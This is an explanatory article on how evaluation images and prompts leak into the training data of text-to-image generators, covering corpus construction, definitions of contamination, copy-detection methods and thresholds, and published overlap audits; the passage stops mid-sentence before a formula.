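# Evaluation images and prompts in the training data of image generators

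## How image generators are trained and tested, and what counts as contamination

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Developers train these programs on tens of millions to billions of captioned pictures from public web pages, and test them on photographs, captions and prompts, many of which are also on public web pages. A test item, or a near copy of one, can therefore end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination or data leakage. It is a problem because people use test scores to predict how a model will handle new requests, and a model's score on items from its training data is a poor predictor of that.

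### From a web page to a training pair

The unit of training data is the image-text pair, a picture and a piece of text that goes with it. On the web that text is usually alt text, which the author of a page writes into the HTML tag that places the image. Screen readers read it aloud to visitors who cannot see the picture, and search engines can use it to index the page without analysing the image. Page authors don't write alt text to train models, and it often describes the picture only roughly. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returns a picture whose whole caption is "sun snow dog".

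LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the non-profit organisation LAION, was then the largest open training corpus of its kind. LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of about three billion web pages roughly every month. It extracted the image tags that had alt text, downloaded the images, and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. The last filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, with an image placed close to a text that describes it. LAION removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. About 90% of the original 50 billion pairs failed, which left 5.85 billion, 2.32 billion of them in English. Because this filter checks whether the text fits the image, a test photograph that appears on a web page with a sensible description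 passes it like any other.

LAION distributes its LAION-5B corpus as a list of links. According to the corpus's datasheet, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, each record holds an image's web address, text, dimensions, CLIP similarity and some automatic content scores, and users download the images themselves. The datasheet recommends no split into training and test sets, and it notes that the corpus contains near-duplicates. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images. It also describes Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned successor of about 5.5 billion pairs that LAION released after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse material. Duplicates matter here because removing one link to a photograph may leave the same photograph in the corpus under another address, with different text.

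Developers can also change the text after the crawl. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who developed a generator add-on called *ELLA*, found alt text too brief and too often irrelevant, so they had a vision-language model write new captions for 30 million web images. In their comparison, LAION captions averaged about 10 words before the rewrite and about 50 after.

Most current generators learn from such pairs by diffusion. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (Hsu, Wang and Schwing, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder first compresses each training picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent *z*. Each training step draws random noise *ε* and a level *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the latent and noise as *t·z* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*, so that *t* = 1 gives the clean latent and *t* = 0 gives pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the level and a numerical encoding of the caption,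 and predicts the clean latent. The training software measures the error and adjusts the model to reduce it, repeating this process across millions of pairs. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and a caption, applies the model in a series of small steps (50 in the paper's tests), and decodes the result into pixels.

### Two families of test

The older family of tests compares a model's output with real captioned photographs. The standard collection is MS-COCO (COCO). *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes gathering its 328,000 images, turning to the photo-sharing site Flickr because amateur photographs there show cluttered everyday scenes more often than a single centred object. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote five captions for each training and validation image, according to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015). To test a generator, researchers commonly draw 30,000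 photographs from the 2014 validation set, take one caption for each, and generate one picture per caption. They then compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between the statistics of the generated and real sets; lower is better. Two smaller collections also recur in this literature. Flickr30k has about 32,000 Flickr photographs with five captions each, and CUB contains photographs of birds.

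Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) point out in *GenEval* that FID takes no account of the prompt, so a model can score well with realistic pictures of the wrong things. To address this, they built a test of the second family, the prompt benchmark, which has no reference photographs. GenEval consists of 553 short prompts, and an object detector checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. DPG-Bench, which Hu and colleagues introduced alongside ELLA, has 1,065 prompts averaging 67 words, and a judge model answers questions about each generated picture.

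Both families remain in use, and Hsu and colleagues report results on each. GenEval scores, however, are nearing the maximum. The best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested in 2023 got 61% of images right, while *RAISE* (2026), a method that checks and revises a generator's output without further training, reaches an overall score of 0.94 out of 1.

A prompt benchmark has no test images, so only its text can leak into training data. But prompt benchmarks share some sources with benchmarks that do have test images. GPT-4 wrote some of the DPG-Bench prompts by expanding COCO captions, and GenEval takes its object names from COCO's 80 categories.

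### What "zero-shot" covers

Papers on image generation often describe their COCO scores as zero-shot. *LAFITE* (2021) defines the term as testing a pre-trained model without training it on any of the downstream data. It contrasts this with the standard setting, where the model trains on pairs from the dataset used for testing. *X&Fuse* (2023) defines zero-shot more narrowly as testing on COCO's validation set without first training on COCO's training set.

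A reader can infer from a zero-shot score that the developers did not deliberately fit the model to COCO, so a good score is some evidence of general ability. Readers rely heavily on this inference. For example, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reported a zero-shot FID of 7.27 for the generator Imagen, which was striking because it beat even models trained on COCO.

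Neither definition settles whether COCO's photographs reached the model by another route. *X&Fuse* applies the zero-shot label to Stable Diffusion, whose developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B. Yet the English portion of that corpus includes at least some COCO images, according to Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*

The most candid disclosure concerns the first DALL-E. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) explain that they left COCO out of their 250 million training pairs but included a filtered part of YFCC100M, the Flickr collection from which, they say, COCO's photographs came. Their training data therefore included a fraction of the COCO validation photographs but none of the captions. They tested whether this overlap mattered and kept the word "zero-shot", which is fair if the word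 means that no COCO captions went into training.

Work on language models sets a stricter standard. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue that exposure to a benchmark's training labels already invalidates a zero-shot claim, and exposure to its test labels invalidates the whole experiment. DALL-E meets even this standard, since the captions never leaked into its training data. But a rule about labels may not suit a model whose output is the image.

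### Three lines of definition

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) classifies cases of leakage by three criteria, and this scheme works well for image generators with one addition.

Cases of contamination differ in what leaked, how closely the copy matches the test image, and where the copy came from. In image-only contamination, the training data included the test image but not its test caption or label. In full contamination, it included both. Because a generator's test also includes text, there is a third case, in which a caption or prompt leaks without any test image. An exact copy is the same image apart from invisible differences such as compression, while a near-duplicate is a crop, an edit or another frame of the same scene. Ramos and colleagues call these "hard" and "soft" leakage. The copy may be in the training portion of the same dataset as the test,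 or in a different dataset.

COCO photograph 391895, used here as an example, shows a man on a moped on a dirt track, with a bridge and mountains behind him. One of its five captions is "A man with a red helmet on a small moped on a dirt road". Another mentions only a man on the back of a motorcycle, and the other three variously add the countryside, the clouds around the mountains and the man's red shirt. *ARO COCO Order fmt*, a file on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the photograph under COCO's 2014 validation set, so it belongs to the pool from which researchers draw images for the usual FID test. The table classifies several hypothetical cases of what a model's training data might contain.

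| What the training data contains | What leaked | Closeness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph from its Flickr page, with the photographer's own title | Image only | Exact copy | Another dataset |
| A crop of it, or the next frame the photographer took, with unrelated alt text | Image only | Near-duplicate | Another dataset |
| The photograph with one of its five captions, from a web page that displays COCO examples | Image and caption (full) | Exact copy | Another dataset |
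| The photograph with all five captions, from COCO's 2017 training set | Image and captions (full) | Exact copy | Same dataset |
| One of the captions, next to a different picture | Caption only | Exact copy of the text | Another dataset |
| One of the captions, when the test is a DPG-Bench prompt that GPT-4 expanded from it | Prompt only | Near copy of the text | Another dataset |

The contamination in the fourth row can arise from COCO alone. Ramos and colleagues note that COCO's 2014 validation set lies inside its 2017 training set, and a second copy of COCO on Hugging Face lists the moped photograph among the training images. A team that trains on the 2017 training set and tests on the 2014 validation set therefore has full contamination.

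Machine-written captions don't fit this scheme well. Suppose a developer has a vision-language model write a new caption for the photograph in the first row. The caption will probably mention a man, a red helmet, a moped and a dirt road. This counts as image-only contamination because no COCO caption has leaked, but the image generator trains on the test photograph paired with a close paraphrase of its test caption.

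### Why a leaked image could matter more to a generator

How much a model gains from an image-only leak depends on its task. In a captioning test, the model receives the moped photograph and must describe it, and software scores the description against the five human ones. A captioning model that trained on the photograph alone has seen the test input but not the reference captions. An image generator instead receives a caption, and the photograph is part of the reference used to score its output. A diffusion model that trained on the photograph has practiced restoring that reference image from noise.

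In an extreme case, a generator that had memorised all 30,000 test photographs and output them in random order, ignoring every caption, would get a perfect FID of zero. Memorising the same photographs without their captions would not give a captioning model any reference captions to reproduce.

This extreme case is artificial and does not show that ordinary leaks change scores. FID compares two whole sets of images rather than matching each output with its corresponding photograph, so a handful of memorised pictures would barely change it. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in DALL-E's score when they removed the overlapping photographs from the comparison.

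### Resemblance, and generated images in later corpora

Training data can improve a model's test score without containing any of the test. Hsu and colleagues argue that the zero-shot FID on COCO gives better scores to models whose training captions and pictures look like COCO's. Their own data differed in both respects. Of their 36 million image-caption pairs, 27 million had captions averaging 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 17 in COCO, and another 4.3 million came from a source made up mainly of stylised art. They think both differences probably worsened their score, though they give no measurement of the effect.

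DALL-E's results support the same conclusion. Its FID on CUB was nearly 40 points worse than the leading earlier system's, even though its training data included copies of some CUB test images. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that their general-purpose approach is poorly suited to specialised subjects. If so, the overall makeup of the training data affected the score more than the copies did.

Resemblance between training and test images does not count as contamination. Decontamination cannot remove it, because deleting copied photographs still leaves a corpus made up mostly of everyday snapshots. Resemblance is not a fault either, since a model that draws street scenes well because it trained on many of them should also draw new ones well. But that is no reason to expect it to draw birds equally well.

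"Contamination" can also mean the presence in training data of generated pictures that people posted online and later crawls collected as if they were photographs. This kind of contamination can harm the quality of the training data even if no test items are involved. Hataya and colleagues simulated it by replacing part of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, with Stable Diffusion's output and training image classifiers on the mixture. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, was 75.7% when it was trained only on real photographs, 72.6% with 40% generated images, and 65.3% with 80%.

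The two problems can still occur together. For the same study, Hataya and colleagues generated 565,000 images using COCO captions as prompts. If someone posts images like these with their prompts, the next crawl may collect a human-written COCO caption paired with an image that was never in COCO. The fifth row of the table covers this case.

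## Searching a training corpus for test images

When a training corpus is open, researchers can search it for copied test photographs. Ramos and colleagues treat the task as an image search, with the test images as queries and the corpus as the collection. Software turns every image in both sets into a short code, which may be a fingerprint of a few dozen bits or a vector of several hundred numbers. For each test image, it finds the corpus images with the most similar codes and keeps the pairs that pass a threshold. A person then checks those pairs, or a sample of them, to see whether they are copies.

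The type of code determines which copies the search can find. The moped photograph from COCO might appear in a corpus as the original file, as a smaller and more compressed version from a blog, as a crop, or as a mirror image with a watermark.

### Hashes

The simplest code is a checksum such as MD5, which software computes from the bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same checksum, and changing one byte changes it. False matches almost never happen, but a checksum misses a visually identical copy if someone has saved the picture again. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, estimates that LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, contains around 500 million byte-for-byte duplicates. Near-duplicates make up almost a third of the corpus's two billion images, so checksums probably miss on the order of 200 million of them.

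A perceptual hash describes the picture instead of the file. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, give the recipe they used for their open training corpus of 104 million image-text pairs. The software converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps the 8 × 8 block of coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each value above the block's median and a 0 for the others. The result is a 64-bit fingerprint. The distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions where their bits differ, called the Hamming distance:

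*d*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) = Σ_b **1**[*h*ᵢ,b ≠ *h*ⱼ,b], with *b* running from 1 to 64.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which compares image and text models, counts two images as duplicates if this distance is at most 2.

Compression and resizing mainly affect fine detail, which the hash discards. Flipping or cropping a picture rearranges the coarse pattern and changes many bits. Aubin and colleagues found that flipped and cropped copies can be as far apart as unrelated images, so no threshold separates the two groups reliably. The hash also produces false matches, because 64 bits record little more than the layout. At a distance of 1, it grouped images of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each showing a small object on a plain background.

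### Embeddings and copy detectors

An embedding is the vector that a neural network computes for an image. Software usually compares two embeddings *q* and *c* by their cosine similarity, *q*·*c* / (|*q*||*c*|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are nearly perpendicular.

Some embeddings come from general-purpose models such as CLIP or DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions. Ramos and colleagues tested how well these models recognise edited pictures. They took 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k, applied 18 edits, and checked whether the closest match among all 31,783 Flickr30k photographs was the original. CLIP did well on crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing. Of the three models tested, DINOv2 was the best on colour changes but did worse on crops and rotations. They chose CLIP, partly because crops and similar changes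 are the most common differences between copies in different datasets, and partly because LAION publishes CLIP embeddings of its images.

However, CLIP can mistake similar images for copies, because it gives similar vectors to pictures that fit the same captions, such as two different photographs of a man on a moped. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, point out that a good classifier needs the vectors for pictures of the same kind of thing to be close together, while copy detection works best when they are far apart unless one picture is a copy of the other.

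Pizzi and colleagues trained their detector, SSCD, to give edited versions of the same picture similar vectors. The training also pushes each vector away from its nearest neighbour among the vectors of other pictures, which spreads the vectors more evenly. As a result, a similarity of 0.8, say, means roughly the same for a beach scene as for a portrait, and a single threshold can work for both. They tested SSCD on a public set of one million reference images and 50,000 queries, 10,000 of them true copies. It scored 56.8 out of 100 on average precision, a measure of how well one threshold separates copies from other pairs. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 32.2, and SimCLR, the general-purpose method on which SSCD builds, scored 13.1. All three were trained on ImageNet.

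The other widely used detector comes from *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (Yokoo, 2021), which describes the prize-winning entry in a competition on the same dataset. The detector represents each image as 256 numbers. It is trained on heavily edited images, with edits that include changing the perspective, shuffling pixels and pasting the image into a small part of another.

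*DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for methods of building training sets, used Yokoo's detector to remove copies of test images from billions of image-text pairs collected from Common Crawl. It discarded every image whose cosine similarity to a test image exceeded 0.604169. On the competition data, 90% of the matches at this threshold were true copies (precision), and the detector found 80% of all copies (recall). CLIP reached the same precision only at a threshold of 0.96, where its recall was 2%.

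The recall of 0.8 depends on the edits as well as the detector. In the competition's final round, which had harder edits, Yokoo's recall was only 0.55 at the same precision. *DataComp* therefore ran a second test with edits that are common on the web. It mixed about 140,000 test images with 560,000 random LAION images, applied the edits and compared Yokoo's detector with CLIP. Yokoo's detector did better on almost all of the edits.

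The table sets out the strengths and weaknesses found in these tests.

| Method | Edits it usually survives | Copies it tends to miss | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum (MD5) | None | Any file that someone has saved again | Practically none |
| Perceptual hash | Mild compression, resizing, small overlays | Flips, crops, colour shifts | Unrelated pictures with the same layout |
| CLIP | Crops, horizontal flips, noise, resizing, if it only has to rank the original first | Most altered copies, if the threshold is strict | Different pictures of similar things |
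| DINOv2 | Colour changes | Crops, rotations | Look-alikes within a narrow subject |
| SSCD | Flips, crops, colour shifts, watermarks | A picture that fills a small part of a collage | Charts from one template, separate photos of one landmark |
| Yokoo's detector | Compression, flips, rotations, greyscale | Severely stretched pictures | About one match in ten on the competition data |

### Indexing the corpus

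Checking the 30,000 photographs of the usual COCO test against every image in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION corpus of 407 million images, would take about 12 trillion comparisons. Researchers avoid most of these with an index, a data structure for finding a vector's likely nearest neighbours without checking every candidate. The most common tool for this is Faiss, an open-source library.

An index saves time but can miss copies. Ramos and colleagues first built a single index for all of LAION-400M and found that it retrieved poorly, so they built a separate one for each block of a million images. Another method sorts the corpus into clusters and compares images only within each cluster, so it misses copies that fall in different clusters. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) used 16,000 clusters, fitted on a sample of two million images.

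The search itself is cheap. According to *Z-Image* (2025), a report on another generator, eight H800 graphics processors (GPUs) take about eight hours to index a billion items and find the 100 nearest neighbours of each. At the report's rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $130, excluding the cost of computing the embeddings. For MONET, deduplication took 2–3% of about 175,000 GPU-hours, while writing new captions took 79%.

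### What a strict threshold misses

Ramos and colleagues counted a pair of images as an exact copy if the cosine similarity of its CLIP embeddings was 0.98 or above, and as a near-duplicate if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. They chose these thresholds by measuring how many pairs of a photograph and its copy would pass, using their 5,000 Flickr30k queries. The search found every unaltered copy at either threshold, but only 8% of the altered copies at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95.

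Suppose a corpus contains copies of 1,000 test images and half of the copies are altered. At a threshold of 0.95, the search finds all 500 unaltered copies and about 80 of the altered ones, or 580 in total. At 0.98, it finds 540. If only a tenth of the copies were altered, the 0.95 threshold would find about 916. The size of the undercount therefore depends on the share of copies that are altered, which researchers don't know before they search.

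These low figures are consistent with CLIP's good results in the earlier test, where the original only had to be more similar to the query than the other 31,782 photographs were. A cropped copy might have a similarity of 0.90 to its original, much higher than to any other photograph, and still fall short of 0.95.

The 16% figure is also an average over all 18 edits, some of which are probably rare among copies on the web, such as 45-degree rotations, inverted colours and red, green or blue tints. A search for ordinary copies may therefore do better, but the CLIP recall of 0.02 at a similar threshold in the DataComp comparison suggests that it can also do worse. Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid counting false matches, and they describe their results as conservative.

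### False matches in a large corpus

A lower threshold would find more of the altered copies, but also more pairs that are not copies. At 0.95, Ramos and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷, or about two in every ten million pairs of different photographs. Their experiment compared each of 5,000 queries with 31,782 wrong candidates, or about 159 million pairs in total, so this rate corresponds to about 33 false matches.

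Even this low rate could produce many false matches in a web corpus. If it held for LAION-400M, each test image would have 407 million × 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 85 false matches, and the 30,000 photographs of a COCO test would have about 2.5 million in total. The experiment produced no false matches at 0.98, but by a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 159 million independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 159 million. At that rate, each test image would have about eight false matches in LAION-400M.

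The error rate measured on Flickr30k cannot be applied directly to the search of LAION-400M. If test images had averaged 85 false matches each, spread evenly, almost every one would have had at least one match. Ramos and colleagues flagged fewer than 11% of the images in each benchmark, so false matches must have been much rarer in LAION than in Flickr30k, or concentrated on a small number of test images. The figure of 85 illustrates how much a small error rate can matter, but it is a poor prediction of the number of errors.

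The rate doesn't transfer partly because the pictures differ. Flickr30k contains photographs from a single sharing site, while a web corpus also has product pictures, charts and posters, many of which look alike. Aubin and colleagues found two bar charts with different data and titles that had an SSCD similarity of 0.92 because both used the same template. The problem is even clearer with narrow subjects. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) measured DINOv2 similarities between real photographs of skin lesions, and only 0.7% of the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90 showed the same lesion. For similar reasons, *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used an SSCD threshold of 0.85 for pictures of embryos, where earlier work on varied images had used 0.6.

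The size of the collection also affects the threshold. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close look-alike of each test image, and the threshold has to exclude the closest one. Common accuracy measures can hide this problem. In the Ramos experiment, an altered copy had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong pair, but that may not be enough. *LCMem* (2025) compared methods for detecting memorised training images. Some of the models it tested could tell true pairs from random ones, yet found at most 7% of the true pairs when the threshold was strict enough to flag only 5% of new images.

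Precision also falls when true copies are rare. In the competition data, a fifth of the queries were copies, far more than one would expect among random web images. The *DataComp* rule flagged about 2.8% of 16.8 billion downloaded images. That is roughly 470 million, or nearly 700 for each of the roughly 700,000 images in the test sets. These are unlikely to all be true copies, even though popular pictures recur many times on the web.

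### Checking the matches

Because error rates vary so much, researchers need to look at the matches from their own search. Aubin and colleagues divided their SSCD pairs into bands 0.05 wide and inspected random pairs from each. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, except for template pictures such as the bar charts, and pairs below 0.75 were only related. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for scoring captions, established by inspection that pairs with a similarity of 0.99 in its data were re-encoded copies of one photograph.

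Anyone inspecting the matches must also decide what counts as a copy. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if both come from the same original picture. An ideal copy detector would therefore ignore the next frame that the moped photographer took, even though it is a near-duplicate and training on it could help a model with the test image. Aubin and colleagues deliberately kept such frames in MONET for variety, while Ramos and colleagues counted near-duplicates, many of which show the same person or object in a different pose. Two careful searches of the same corpus can therefore report different amounts of overlap if they define a copy differently.

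Checking 2.5 million candidate pairs by eye, at five seconds each, would take about 3,500 hours. A vision-language model can do some of this work. The model used in *VL-Dedup* (2026), a method for finding duplicates in image-text data, needed 0.437 GPU-seconds per pair, so checking the same candidates would take about 300 GPU-hours. Automatic checking has trouble with the same borderline cases as people do. All 371 pairs that the method still wrongly merged in its COCO test were near-identical images that COCO lists separately.

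### Deduplication and decontamination

The same tools are used for deduplication and decontamination, which are easy to confuse. Deduplication compares a corpus with itself and keeps one image from each group of copies, while decontamination compares the corpus with a test set and removes every copy of a test image. If a corpus contains the moped photograph 40 times, perfect decontamination removes all 40 copies, but perfect deduplication leaves one, so the model still trains on the test image.

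Developers of image generators often deduplicate training data to stop their models from reproducing training pictures. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, tested this by comparing a model trained after removing only exact duplicates with one trained after also removing near-duplicates, identified with an SSCD threshold of 0.5. The test used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each. If at least ten pictures for a caption were nearly identical to one another, they counted as probably memorised. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of such cases to about a fifth.

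Deduplication can make contamination less harmful, since a model is less likely to memorise a test photograph that appears once in its training data than one that appears 40 times. But it does not reliably catch pictures that differ in only one region, such as shop photographs of the same furniture on carpets of different colours. Webster extracted 71 exact copies of training images from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and 45 copies that differed from training images in this way. The figures for version 2, whose developers had deduplicated the data with a perceptual hash, were 4 and 21.

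A corpus with no test images can still contain many duplicates. Metzger (2023), in *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers*, applied the DataComp rule to figures from two archives of scientific papers, removing 0.7% of one set and 0.4% of the other, but did not deduplicate either. Metzger kept DataComp's threshold of 0.604169, although many of the figures were graphs and plots, on which another copy detector, SSCD, makes false matches. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) used the DataComp method on photographs from LAION-2B, which are closer to the data the DataComp team chose it for.

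Deduplication and decontamination may need different thresholds. When a developer removes images from a corpus of billions, a false match removes one training image unnecessarily, while a missed copy can spoil a test item, so a looser threshold makes sense for decontamination. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes this approach for text, requiring a similarity of 0.95 between two training samples but only 0.80 when one of them comes from a test. By contrast, *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) used an SSCD threshold of 0.95 for both purposes in its training corpus for vision-language models, to limit false matches.

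### Removing images from the corpus or the test set

Researchers who find a copied test image can remove it from the corpus or from the test. Ramos and colleagues recommend removing it from the corpus where possible, because this keeps the test intact. But this only helps models that have not been trained yet. For an existing model, researchers can drop the affected test images and recalculate the score, as Ramesh and colleagues did for DALL-E.

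Dropping test images produces a score that is not directly comparable with published scores on the full set, unless someone recalculates those too. A false match also removes a scarce test item instead of one training image among billions, so a stricter threshold makes sense. One image can belong to several test items. In the audit of caption-scoring benchmarks, copies of 98 test images affected 681 test samples.

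A third option is to publish the matches without removing them from the data. Wiedmann and colleagues compared FineVision with the images of 66 test sets and studied the effect of removing the flagged images. They released the full corpus, reasoning that a high similarity does not prove contamination. Other researchers can therefore choose their own threshold, but anyone who trains on the corpus unfiltered will also train on the copies.

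### When only links or embeddings remain

Like LAION-5B, the DataComp pool is a list of links, which can stop working. Ramos and colleagues could download only about 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in GCC, a collection of captioned web pictures. When Metzger rebuilt the smallest DataComp pool, some images had disappeared, and the baseline model's scores differed slightly from the published ones. A missing image may still have been in an earlier model's training data, so finding no copy of a test image among the surviving images does not show that the model wasn't trained on one.

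Published embeddings let researchers search for pictures they can no longer download, but only with the model that produced the embeddings. For LAION that model is CLIP, which misses most altered copies at strict thresholds. Without the pictures, researchers cannot compute SSCD vectors or check matches by eye. Ramos and colleagues also found that LAION's stored embeddings did not fully match those from CLIP's official code, so they had to resize their test images the way LAION's software does. Otherwise, a small mismatch could push an exact copy's similarity score below 0.98.

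The DataComp pool has a similar limitation. Its team published links, checksums and CLIP embeddings, but not the similarity scores from Yokoo's detector. Outsiders cannot tell how close the remaining images came to the threshold without downloading them and rerunning the detector.

Some newer projects also publish image embeddings. Aubin and colleagues provide SSCD, CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings for every image in MONET, along with ready-made indexes, and Wiedmann and colleagues provide SSCD embeddings for their 66 test sets. If both teams used the same version of SSCD, anyone could search MONET for those test images without downloading any images, though they would need the images to check the matches.

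## How test images enter web corpora, and how much overlap has been found

Developers who exclude every benchmark from their training data can still train on benchmark photographs, because those photographs were on the web before researchers chose them for a test, and publishing the test put more copies online. Public datasets also contain copies, and some pretrained components from other teams were trained on them.

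### Photographs from the same site

The images in COCO, Flickr30k and OpenImages all come from Flickr. OpenImages has about two million labelled photographs and supplies the pictures for TextCaps, a captioning test. Ramos and colleagues also list Flickr as the source of ImageNet's validation and test images. Flickr supplies training data too. YFCC100M consists entirely of Flickr images, and a general web crawl can collect Flickr photographs from Flickr itself or from any page that embeds them.

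Datasets drawn from the same site sometimes include the same photographs. Ramos and colleagues found exact copies of about 1.5% of COCO's test and validation photographs in the training portion of OpenImages, most likely because both datasets took images from Flickr. DALL-E's training data overlaps with COCO for the same reason, since it includes images from YFCC100M, which also came from Flickr.

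The same photograph can enter a single dataset twice. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues found that 890 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had near-duplicates in its training set. Ramos and colleagues used a different detector and flagged 1,680, of which 789 were exact copies.

### Copies that a benchmark brings online

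Publishing a test puts more copies of its images online. Dataset pages on Hugging Face show COCO photographs next to their captions, and blog posts and tutorials can reprint examples. A crawler that collects the moped photograph from a dataset page may also collect one of its test captions, and the pair would probably pass LAION's filters.

Nobody knows how much of the overlap comes from such pages, because Ramos and colleagues counted the copies in LAION-400M without tracing them to their web addresses. Some developers guard against the risk. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) describes training data that software gathered partly by exploring the web. The developers blocked the software from visiting Hugging Face and the benchmark projects' sites.

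### Datasets inside other datasets

Many developers build a training set by pooling public collections, some of which contain parts of one another. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* examines three of these collections, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Each consists of images, captions and human ratings of how well the captions fit, and researchers use them to train and test models that score captions. Within each collection, the overlap between training and test data is 2.2% for Spica and zero for the other two.

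Three teams built the Polaris, Spica and Nebula collections one after another and drew on shared source images. Each team split its own data carefully, but test samples from one collection still appear in the training sets of the others. Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, and Nebula's contains 50.2%. The Polaris training set contains 43.3% of Spica's test samples and 24.4% of Nebula's. For 96.7% of the image-caption pairs that Spica's training set shares with the Polaris test, the average human rating is also identical, so a judge model trained on Spica has already been trained on the correct answers for those pairs. In the terms used here, this is full contamination.

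Copies that spread this way are easy to find. The audit first matched images by a hash of their pixels and captions by identical text. A second pass also counted re-encoded images and slightly different captions as matches, which raised the four large overlap figures by less than one percentage point. But exact matching misses many copies on the web, because sites resize and recompress pictures.

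Pooling datasets also carries over errors from the source collections. *Bee* (2025) describes Honey-Data-15M, a training set for vision-language models assembled from open collections. Its developers compared it with all 66,682 samples in their tests and found 29 overlaps, concentrated in a few benchmarks such as MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. They had not deliberately included test data, and they suspect that the copies came from web crawls used to build the collections.

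### What the components have already seen

Most image generators contain parts that other teams trained. *Shifted Diffusion for Text-to-image Generation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such generator, Corgi. Its developers say their own training data, 900 million image-text pairs, does not overlap with COCO, CUB or two other test collections.

During Corgi's training, each picture passes through three CLIP models that OpenAI had trained earlier. Their combined outputs form a list of 1,536 numbers, and Corgi's decoder learns to draw a picture from that list. When a user types a caption, another part of Corgi predicts such a list from it, and the decoder turns the list into an image. OpenAI's check of CLIP's training data had found overlap of up to 21.5% with some test sets. Even if the claim about Corgi's 900 million pairs is true, CLIP may have learned from the same photographs.

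More recent generators rely on even more outside models. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (Li, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA generator that starts from a pretrained language model. Its image tokenizer, which converts pictures into codes and back, comes from another generator, Emu3.5. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, wrote many of the training captions, and a judge model, HPSv3, scored some of the results. Each of these models has its own training data, which a search of the generator's corpus would not cover.

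How much contamination a component can pass on probably depends on what it does. CLIP gives the decoder a compact description of a picture, with far less detail than the picture itself, so a test photograph in CLIP's training data should matter less than one in the generator's. A captioning model that has learned COCO's captions might write close paraphrases of them for any COCO photographs in the corpus. A contaminated judge model could affect the scores of every generator it rates, including those whose own training data contains no test material. These mechanisms are plausible, but their effects haven't been measured, and the overlap rates below don't include them.

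### The JFT-300M audit

JFT-300M is a Google collection of 300 million images from across the web. Sun and colleagues used it in 2017 to study how image recognition improves with more data, and they considered some overlap with their test sets almost certain. They compared image embeddings and found that JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 1,648 of the roughly 8,000 COCO validation photographs they had reserved for testing, or 21%. It also contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 11%. For Pascal VOC, an older recognition benchmark, the figures were 201 of 4,952 images in the 2007 test set and 84 of 1,449 in the 2012 validation set.

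The team then removed the affected images from the tests and recalculated the scores. On ImageNet, the model pre-trained on JFT-300M rose from 79.2% to 79.3% accuracy, while a model trained only on ImageNet stayed at 77.5%. On COCO, where models find objects and draw boxes around them, the detector pre-trained on JFT-300M fell from 57.1 to 56.8 on the more lenient of two scores, while one pre-trained on ImageNet stayed at 54.0. The other changes on these two benchmarks were 0.1 points or less.

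A small change in an average can hide a large effect on a few images, so it helps to work out what the ImageNet result allows. Let *p* be the share of test images with near-duplicates, *D* the accuracy on those images and *R* the accuracy on the rest. The accuracy on the full test is

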